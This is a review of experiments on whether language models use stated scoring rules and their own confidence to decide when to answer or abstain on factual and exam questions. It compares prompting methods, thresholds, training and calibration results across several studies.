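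Researchers routinely check that human subjects understand an experiment's instructions. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists comprehension questions among the standard principles of experimental economics and reviews 12 published papers that ran economic experiments on language models. Nearly all left out both worked examples and comprehension questions. The study it cites for using comprehension questions, by Chen and colleagues, included them because it compared models with people and the human experiment had them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the other researchers thought their tasks too simple to need a check. They may have been right, but without a check, a poor choice could mean either that the model misunderstood the payoffs or that it understood them and chose poorly anyway.

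Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, required models to pass a competence test before each game. For a set of gambles, they checked whether a model switched consistently between preferring the gamble and preferring a sure amount. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. A model could pass without understanding the gambles, since it could switch consistently at the wrong point. Even after passing, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes acted against its stated strategy and took greater risks when the gambles involved losses. These models are now several generations old, so the finding is best read as an early sign of a gap between what models say and what they choose.

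### Exam questions and hidden prizes

Wu and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four-option multiple-choice questions. They used 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA), 1,531 from the general-knowledge test MMLU and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The prompt listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, which always scored 0, and instructed the model to score as high as possible.

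If a correct answer earns R instead of 1 and a wrong answer loses L, the stated threshold becomes L/(R + L). The settings were chosen to spread this threshold widely. A random guess among the four options has a one-in-four chance of being right.

| Points if correct | Points if wrong | Answering pays above a probability of | Average score of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | never pays | −0.75 |
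| 1 | −8 | 0.89 | −5.75 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.80 | −2.75 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | −1 | 0.11 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the top row, a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so refusing is always best. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on the GPQA questions. They also refused some questions under the bottom three settings, where even a random guess gains points on average.

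Wu and colleagues suspected that the models could reason about the payoffs but failed to do so when they also had to solve a question and judge their own confidence. To test this, they replaced the question with four boxes, one of which held a prize, and kept the same scoring for choosing correctly, choosing wrongly and declining. They measured how often each model declined across 100 versions of the story, some with temple doors, stage curtains or playing cards. With 0 points for the prize and −1 for an empty box, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time.

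This is the largest contrast in the literature between a payoff problem posed alone and the same payoffs attached to a real question. But the tasks also differ in how obvious the chance of being right is. In the gamble it is one in four, so choosing a box loses 0.75 points on average. On the exam, a model that was certain of its answer would expect to lose nothing by answering, because a correct answer and a refusal both score 0. Overconfidence could therefore explain some of the answering. Such confidence was misplaced, since the models averaged under 50% correct on GPQA, but it is a failure to judge one's own knowledge rather than a failure to apply a payoff rule.

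The near-perfect refusals of unfavourable gambles also overstate how well the models reasoned about gambles. When the gamble was favourable and the model should always have chosen a box, six of nine refusal rates were closer to the ideal of zero than on the exam questions, and three were not. A model with a general reluctance to gamble would decline nearly every unfavourable gamble without calculating anything. The refusals are therefore good evidence that the models could make the right choice when the payoffs were against them, but weaker evidence that they did so by comparing expected scores.

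### Why separate prompts helped

Wu and colleagues then tried to help the models combine the skills they had shown separately. Their stepwise prompt asked for an answer, a confidence and a comparison of expected scores, in that order and within one response. Prompt chaining instead used a separate prompt for each task and passed each output to the next prompt. The first prompt was the ordinary exam question, with no mention of points.

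The table gives scores averaged over the six models. A score of 1 means every answer was correct, and refusing every question scores 0.

| Prompt | MedQA, +1/−8 | MMLU, +1/−8 | GPQA, +1/−8 | GPQA, +8/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of points | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Points stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Points stated, stepwise | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Points stated, chained | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

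Telling the models about a penalty of 8 hardly changed their scores, and the stepwise instructions added almost nothing. Chaining helped a lot, but on GPQA the average model would still have scored higher by refusing every question. Where guessing was worthwhile, chaining slightly lowered scores because the models refused questions they should have attempted. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse there.

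They argue that chaining helps because it prompts a calculation that the models can do but otherwise skip. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify outputs by whether they contained an explicit expected-value calculation. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, an average of 8.9% of stepwise outputs contained one, compared with 50.1% of chained outputs. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 1.9% to 98.1%.

Two sampled outputs illustrate the difference. Both concern an answer with a confidence of 0.95, a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8. One output contains the calculation:

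0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−8) = 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

Refusing scores 0, so the model should answer, as the output correctly concludes. The other output contains no calculation. It describes confidence as high and the penalty as significant, then concludes that the potential loss outweighs the potential gain.

Reasoning only from the size of the penalty would lead to refusal at almost any confidence, whereas the payoffs favour answering above 0.89. At a confidence of 0.85, refusing would be right by luck, since answering would score 0.85 − 1.20 = −0.35 on average. In such cases, a researcher who looked only at refusals could not tell this reasoning from a correct calculation of the expected score. This output is too cautious, while the main result was that the models as a group refused too seldom.

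The calculation can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o-mini included one in only 10.3% of its chained outputs on GPQA, yet chaining raised its score from −4.33 to −0.97. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share rose much more, from zero to 58.9%, but the score improved less, from −2.90 to −2.13. Perhaps chaining also helps because the model has already produced an answer and a confidence when it considers the payoffs. The remaining problem then resembles the gamble, with a stated chance, stated points and no question to solve. In a single response, the model can go back to answering as if it were taking an exam.

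The quality of the confidence estimate also affected the score. When Wu and colleagues passed on only the model's chosen letter, without its reasoning, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely, and its final score was better in 10 of 12 comparisons. A model that reads its own argument for an answer may judge how persuasive the argument sounds.

Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before they answer, but the two that Wu and colleagues tested on GPQA, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still needed the separate prompts. With a penalty of 8, o3-mini scored −1.69 when the prompt did not mention points, −1.74 when it did and −0.52 with chaining. DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68, −1.41 and −0.23. Even with chaining, both models would have scored higher by refusing every question.

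The stepwise scores of these two models are less trustworthy. With a penalty of 4, they were −2.74 and −2.72, far below the roughly −0.5 that the same models scored with no guidance and close to the −2.75 that random guessing on every question would score. A problem with the format of the replies, or with how the software read them, seems more likely than the instructions reducing two strong models to guessing.

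### Following the threshold or following the wording

A refusal rate close to the ideal can still mislead, because a model may abstain for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Moon designed a study around this problem, using a wording from the later, *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. For a threshold of 0.75, a line after the question tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and that an abstention counts as 75% correct. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error.

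A model can benefit from following this rule only if it is allowed to abstain, applies the threshold to a probability of being correct, and has a usable estimate of that probability and acts on it. A prompt that names abstention as a permitted reply meets only the first condition, but it can raise the abstention rate by itself.

Moon worked mainly with 12 versions of four open models, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The versions came from three stages of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Further tests used other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All the models answered short factual questions, so the results may not carry over to long answers or to the much larger commercial models. In three model families, the larger model responded more strongly to a stated threshold. Moon is the only author. According to Moon's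 records, the analysis plan was written before the main run, but its only external timestamp is from after the models had produced their outputs and before anyone had graded them.

To separate the effect of the threshold from that of the wording, Moon varied both on the same 500 questions. Half of the prompts included the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the 12 versions abstained on average.

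| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule calls for more abstention at a higher threshold. The line increased abstention even when the prompt contained no rule.

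Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the model abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule, 10% under another, and 9% when asked for a short reply. When it was invited to say "I don't know" and given no threshold, it abstained 55% of the time.

Abstention was already at 93%, so a stricter threshold could raise it only a little. But four of the other open models abstained between 38% and 66% of the time with the line in place, and the stricter threshold added at most 3.4 points in those models, so the ceiling doesn't explain the weak response.

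The decisions on individual questions support the same conclusion. A reporter with a settled probability should never decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and answer it at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, an average of 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal across five thresholds. For the final version of OLMo 3, the share was 40.1%. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold may have shifted the model's probability and that noise could add some reversals.

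Reversals were rare with the line, which leaves a possible defence of the models. A reporter who gives almost every answer a probability below 0.5 should abstain almost everywhere, whatever the threshold. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and when forced to answer those it was right only 32% of the time, so its abstentions were mostly prudent. But when asked how likely its answers were to be correct, it gave a probability of 90% or more for 93% of them, so its stated confidence did not reveal any low estimates it may have had.

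The evidence is less clear on whether the models declined the right questions. Moon compared their abstentions with a policy that abstained equally often but chose the questions by P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when a fresh prompt asks whether its proposed answer is correct. On average, the models withheld about seven more correct answers per hundred abstentions than this policy did. The figure varied widely, and in some versions the models chose better than the policy. It also depended on how Moon treated answers that differed between prompts and decided what counted as an abstention. Many replies expressed ignorance but did not declare it in the first sentence, so a simple text search missed abstentions that a grading model recognised.

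### Supplying the probability

All these failures could come from models judging their own accuracy poorly, so Moon ran a separate probe that didn't require that judgement. Moon gave the model a question, its own earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct and the threshold rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare the supplied probability, which ranged from 20% to 95%, with the threshold.

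Responsiveness is calculated from G(c, t), the probability that the model answers when the supplied probability is c and the threshold is t. For c = 60, 70, 80 or 85%, the rule says to answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9, so G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9) should be 1. For c = 20, 40 or 95%, the rule recommends the same action at both thresholds, so the difference should be 0. Responsiveness is the average difference over the first four values of c minus the average over the other three. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. A model that responds gradually scores less than 1 even if its switching points are correct, and a fairly gradual response would score 0.22.

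Responsiveness averaged 0.037 across the 12 versions. It averaged 0.182 in an abstract version of the probe, where the prompt mentioned a quiz question and a candidate answer without showing either. The difference is in the same direction as the one Wu and colleagues found, but results varied widely between models.

| Model (final version) | With the question and the model's own answer | Abstract version |
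|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.093 | 0.155 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.053 | 0.479 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.006 | 0.043 |
| SmolLM3 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Average of all 12 versions | 0.037 | 0.182 |

Tulu 3 accounts for most of the contrast. Without its three versions, the abstract average falls to about 0.10. OLMo 2 barely responded in either setting. Since it didn't show that it could apply the rule, its poor decisions don't count as a gap between comprehension and behaviour. OLMo 3 responded in the expected direction but much too weakly. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the supplied probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from 55% to 68%.

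When Tulu 3 could see its own answer, its decisions depended about as much on its own estimate, P(True), as on the number in the prompt. It may therefore have applied the threshold to a mixture of the two, which would look like insensitivity in the probe. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the number in the prompt, so its weak response is better evidence that it failed to apply the threshold. The abstract version also used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold, so its figures are sensitive to the exact wording.

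The gap is clearer in two larger open models. In the version with a real question and the model's own answer, Qwen3-14B reached a responsiveness of 0.46 and Phi-4 reached 0.31, so both could use a supplied probability at least roughly. But when they had to decide for themselves with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4. The probe results for these models are based on 20 questions each and have no margins of error.

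The high confidence that both models stated explains why they barely responded to the threshold, but not why they abstained so often. Qwen3-14B stated a probability of 90% or more for 87% of its answers, and Phi-4 for 95%, so few answers should have fallen between the two thresholds. Models that confident should also have answered nearly everything at a threshold of 0.5. With the line in place, however, Qwen3-14B abstained on 63% of questions at that threshold and Phi-4 on 38%.

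A good score doesn't show that a model is following the threshold either. Without the "I abstain" line, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored clearly better at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining. But it didn't abstain more when the threshold was higher. Its abstention rate was 40% at a threshold of 0.5 and 37% at 0.9.

### Training a model on thresholds

If models don't apply a stated threshold unprompted, training might teach them to. Moon trained OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions, with the rule stated at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Each training example showed an answer if the model's P(True), adjusted to match its actual accuracy, exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. At the 0.9 threshold, only 3.3% of the questions had an example with an answer.

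The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9, so it had learned something about those two settings. But at 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered at least as many as at 0.5. At 0.75, also unseen in training, it answered 1% and scored no better than it would have by always abstaining. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, it answered about 93% at 0.75. The untrained model answered 97% with the same request, so this one-line request largely undid the training.

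Training at four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at the unseen 0.75. Its decisions reversed between thresholds on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% after training at two thresholds. It also scored better than always abstaining at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. It failed a test that Moon had fixed before the run, which measured how closely its decisions at each new threshold agreed with the rule used to train it. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the stated threshold, since it may depart from its training rule and still follow the threshold. Asking for a short reply still brought the answer rate back up to 93%. This version was added after the main plan, ran only once and had 50% more training examples, so the improvement may come as much from the extra training as from the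 extra thresholds.

Moon also tried to train the model to state better-calibrated confidence. Two of the three attempts collapsed, with the model giving the same figure, 29%, for about 99% of its answers. In a single replication on 500 questions, Qwen2.5-7B learned more from both kinds of training. After training, its decisions beat always abstaining at the unseen threshold of 0.75, which they had not done before. The failures on OLMo 3 therefore don't show that models in general can't be trained to follow a threshold.

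Leaving the comparison to a separate program avoids some of these problems. The program reads P(True), adjusts it using questions whose answers are known, and releases the model's answer only if the result exceeds the threshold, so the share of questions answered can't rise as the threshold does. On OLMo 3, this method beat both the trained and the untrained model at 0.75 when Moon used all 2,540 labelled questions for the adjustment. With only 100, it did worse than always abstaining. The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones the model will face. Across the 12 versions, an adjustment based on one collection of trivia questions let through 29% of answers on another collection at a threshold of 0.75, and scored lower there than always abstaining would have.

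## Experiments on answering or abstaining under stated penalties

Most other experiments don't test whether the model understands the payoffs. Researchers tell the model the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, then record whether it answers questions it may get wrong. The results therefore can't show whether a model misread the payoffs or ignored them, but the experiments cover larger models and a far wider range of penalties.

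### Stating the rubric in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the fullest case for telling models the payoffs before they answer. Their paper is the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Graders have long deducted points for errors, but usually after the model has answered, when it can no longer adjust. A single fixed deduction also can't suit every question, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore keep the earlier version's proposal to state the scoring next to each question, which they call an "open rubric".

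Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the prompt did not mention scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it ranks higher on any leaderboard that counts only correct answers. When the prompt explained that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. This is a very large change for one added instruction. But the no-penalty rubric they describe also tells the model to guess if unsure, so GPT-5-mini didn't have to work out for itself that guessing would improve its expected score.

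The main case study used four frontier models from 2025. Each answered the SimpleQA questions without mention of scoring and again with a stated threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. As in Moon's experiment, the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues ran a small test with equivalent deductions for errors instead, which suggested similar performance. The table converts everything to the usual scale, on which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error minus the penalty.

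| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The two columns with no stated rule show the same answers graded in two ways, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong on about 30% of the questions and declined to answer about a third. The other three models declined between 1% and 7%. Stating the penalty raised every model's score, and the models that had declined least gained most, except for Gemini 3 Pro. With one exception, the models also abstained more each time the threshold rose. The small open models in Moon's study showed almost no such response.

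At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four models scored below zero, which is what a program that always abstains would score. Answering breaks even when accuracy equals the stated threshold, so the models' answers must have been right less than 75% of the time at the first threshold and less than 90% of the time at the second. With no rule stated, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong. Withholding one in six of those wrong answers, and none of the right ones, would have been enough for a positive score at 0.75.

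Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence. That is plausible, but they didn't ask the models how likely their answers were to be right, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models were overconfident or ignored the threshold. A model would lose points in the same way if it considered itself 95% sure but was right 70% of the time, or if it put its chances at 70% and answered anyway.

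Another part of the study suggests that the models failed to use information in their output about which answers were doubtful. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed and replaced the answer with an abstention if they did not. With a stated penalty of 1, this procedure raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. The gains for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were smaller.

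They included the procedure to make a point about developers' incentives. If the prompt doesn't state the scoring, checking for agreement lowers accuracy in all four models (Grok 4 drops from 0.49 to 0.36), so a developer who cares about leaderboards will not adopt it. When the prompt states the scoring, the procedure helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, abstaining has no benefit and the procedure instead picks the better of the two answers, so that result is less impressive than it looks.

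### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) centres its test, RiskEval, on the missing measure of confidence. The ten models tested included the smaller members of the GPT-5 family, two of Google's Gemini Flash models and several open models, two of which reason at length before answering. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard expert questions), the hardest part of GPQA, and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

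The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, deducted λ points for a wrong one and gave 0 for replying "ABSTAIN". It asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. The penalty λ ranged from 0.1 to 100, which put the confidence threshold for answering between 0.09 and 0.99. The prompt never stated this threshold.

Each reply contained both a decision and a confidence, so Wang and colleagues could check whether the two agreed. They measured policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model's decision was optimal under the payoffs, given its stated confidence. They also calculated what the model would have scored if a program had made each decision by comparing the stated confidence with the threshold.

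The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same across penalties, which is necessary for a test that varies the payoffs. Consistency was high up to a penalty of 5, mainly because answering everything is usually the right choice at those penalties, and it fell abruptly at 10.

The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Wang and colleagues divided each score by 1 + λ to make the penalties comparable. On this scale an error scores between −0.91 and −0.99, a correct answer scores at most 0.09, and abstaining still scores 0. A model's score is therefore roughly the negative of the share of questions it answered wrongly.

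| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from the model's own decisions | Score if a program had applied the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

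The most striking case was GPT-5-nano, which stated an average confidence of about one half but kept answering when the penalty for an error was at least ten times the reward for a correct answer. On GPQA at the same penalties, its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 0.5% of the time.

With thresholds above 0.9 and an average confidence of 0.51, the program abstains on nearly every question, so GPT-5-nano's −0.004 is close to the 0 that anyone would score by never answering. At these penalties, all ten models would have scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam by always abstaining than by following their own stated confidence, though the difference is tiny for GPT-5-nano and large for Qwen3-Next. The recovered points therefore show that GPT-5-nano should have abstained, given its low stated confidence, but not that its confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

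Qwen3-Next failed differently. It was wrong on about four questions in five but stated an average confidence of 0.94, so on many questions answering was consistent with its stated confidence. Even a program that applied the threshold perfectly to those confidences would have lost a lot of points. Correcting this model's confidence would help much more than teaching it to compare confidence with a threshold.

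Wang and colleagues then told the models to use the stated confidence when deciding, and to abstain when not confident enough. Abstention and consistency barely changed. This makes it less likely that the models answered only because the original prompt asked for their "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only in the list of points. Wu, Tam and colleagues similarly found that stepwise instructions within one response added almost nothing.

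The comparison assumes that the model acts on the confidence it states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than the number it writes down, and one of their results supports this. On school arithmetic, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.81 but kept answering at penalties of 10 and above, so its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only 2% of the time. It was right so often, however, that its decisions scored 0.005, while the program following its stated confidence would have scored 0.002. Perhaps GPT-5-nano had a better estimate than it reported, or it may simply answer everything, which would also score well on easy questions.

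Frontier models in the *Nature* study did abstain more as the threshold rose, and several factors could explain the difference. The prompts stated the threshold, so the models didn't have to derive it. The models were also larger, and the questions tested recall of isolated facts, where a model may more easily detect that it doesn't know the answer. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time on the same models.

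### When abstention does follow confidence

Wang and colleagues conclude that current models have useful estimates of their own uncertainty but don't use them to make decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, seem to conclude the opposite. They measured the model's confidence before it had the option to abstain, then tested whether that confidence predicted which questions it would later decline.

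Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B. In the first phase, each model had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to that option and used a separate set of questions to adjust these probabilities to match its actual accuracy. In a second pass, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

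In the next phase, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although all of them did. It had been right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer. Now it abstained on 56.6% and was right on 69.1% of the rest. An increase of 10 percentage points in its earlier confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its subject matter or the availability of relevant material on Wikipedia. But confidence was far from a complete explanation, since a statistical model using it alone had a fit of 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1.

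The correlation could also arise without the model assessing its own knowledge. A model picks from a list by giving each option a probability. If the option to abstain has a modest fixed score, it can win when the four answers share the probability evenly, but not when one answer has nearly all of it. Kumaran and colleagues address this with the models' verbal confidence ratings, which came from a separate pass and correlated only weakly with the probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4). In all four models, the ratings helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities, although they were worse than the probabilities at identifying correct answers.

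To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activations. They took 25 questions where Gemma strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 where it only slightly did, then subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's. Adding this difference to the activations on 500 other questions should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

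This shows that something inside Gemma controls abstention and that researchers can turn it up or down, but it is less certain that this something is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference between the groups may partly encode a readiness to abstain. Their follow-up analysis attributes 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers. But a model that always outputs its most probable option abstains exactly when the abstain option is most probable, so this explanation is nearly circular. As Gemma went from answering 33.5% of the questions to answering 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions it had declined were only a little harder for it than the ones it had answered.

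The last phase is the closest to a scoring rule. The prompt told the model to silently rate the probability that its answer was right, to give the answer if this exceeded T%, and otherwise to choose the option that passed the question to a more knowledgeable model. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The prompt gave the threshold directly and attached no points, so the model didn't have to derive anything from payoffs.

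Both the threshold and the earlier confidence affected abstention. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the trade-off with what they call the scale, the number of points of threshold that one extra point of confidence offsets. A model that compares the two directly has a scale of 1.

| Model | Scale | Effect of 10 more points of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | Offsets 18 points of threshold |
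| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | Offsets 14.9 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | Offsets 10.5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | Offsets 6.6 points |

Only Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the threshold. GPT-4o gave it too much, but also had a strong general tendency to abstain. At 80% confidence, it should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80, but it switched gradually, around a threshold of about 46. With a threshold of 60, it would therefore abstain more often than not on answers in which it had 80% confidence.

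Gemma's figure needs particular caution. Under the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one under which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%, so the 0.66 describes Gemma under that wording. Errors in measuring confidence would also lower the figure, and Gemma's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. For similar reasons, the other models' scales depend on how the researchers adjusted the raw probabilities. If GPT-4o acts on its unadjusted probabilities, which are more extreme, its scale would be above 1 even if it compared them with the threshold perfectly.

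These results rule out the claim that models make no use of their confidence. When a prompt invites abstention, a model's confidence tends to be low on the questions it declines, and it declines more when told a higher threshold. RiskEval shows that a penalty alone often fails to produce this behaviour, and that the number a model writes down can be very different from whatever determines its choice. A model could have an internal cut-off, such as GPT-4o's 77%, that stays roughly the same when the payoffs change.

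Kumaran and colleagues dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. Their finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model they kept therefore applies only to models that abstain reasonably often. Most of the models in RiskEval abstained too rarely under its prompts to have been kept in that study.

### Payoffs combined with written guidance

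If models respond to an explicit invitation but not to a penalty, it matters which part of a prompt does the work. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, separated the parts. Their prompt asks for a confidence, announces payoffs (in the standard version, 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know") and adds five written principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering has the higher expected score when

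p − (1 − p) > 0.4,

which means when the probability of being correct is above 0.7.

They tested it mainly on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess, to see whether it had declined questions it would have got wrong or simply declined a lot of questions. Their targeting score is the share of would-be errors that the model withheld minus the share of would-be correct answers that it withheld. Declining at random scores 0, and declining every error and nothing else scores 1. The results for GPT-5 mini show what each part contributes.

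| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without written principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Adding the principles left the payoffs unchanged, so the best policy was still to answer when confidence was above 0.7, yet GPT-5 mini's answer rate fell from 68% to 56%. A model that had worked out the threshold from the payoffs would have had no reason to change. The extra abstentions were mostly on questions it had answered wrongly, so the principles, rather than the payoffs, moved its behaviour closer to the best policy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B responded only weakly to the payoffs, and most of their improvement came from the principles.

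Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, changing one at a time. They seem to have left out the written principles, since the first row of their comparison matches the results without them. The thresholds below follow from the payoffs, and the share of questions answered follows from the other rates they report.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Errors withheld | Correct answers given | Questions answered |
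|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 78% | 68% | 43% |

Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 raises the confidence threshold for answering from 0.70 to 0.99, but GPT-5 mini's behavior barely changed. RiskEval found the same for this model. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, but GPT-5 mini still did not maximize its score. When a correct answer earned 1 point, it should always have abstained, but it answered about 43% of the questions. When a correct answer earned 100 points, it should have answered nearly every question, but it declined a quarter.

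The changes are mostly in sensible directions, so GPT-5 mini wasn't ignoring the numbers altogether. Attaching a number to abstaining seems to make that option more attractive, while attaching one to errors has very little effect. Kalai and colleagues chose to reward abstention because they thought the incentive would be easier to understand. For GPT-5 mini, a reward may work better simply because it puts a large positive number next to the option of saying "I don't know". Zong and colleagues also report that multiplying all three payoffs by the same factor barely changes behaviour. In theory, behaviour shouldn't change, but a model that mostly ignored the sizes of the numbers would show the same result.

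Even with the combined prompt, GPT-5 mini was right on only 64.5% of the questions it answered, below the 70% needed to break even with abstaining under the stated payoffs. Its average score works out to about 0.34, less than the 0.4 available for always saying "I don't know". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B also fell below 70%. A simpler prompt, which told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain but gave no payoffs, led GPT-5 mini to answer 29% of the questions with 78% accuracy. This would have averaged about 0.45 under the same payoffs. But the simpler prompt isn't a dependable substitute, because it made Llama decline almost everything and left Gemini answering 70% of the questions.

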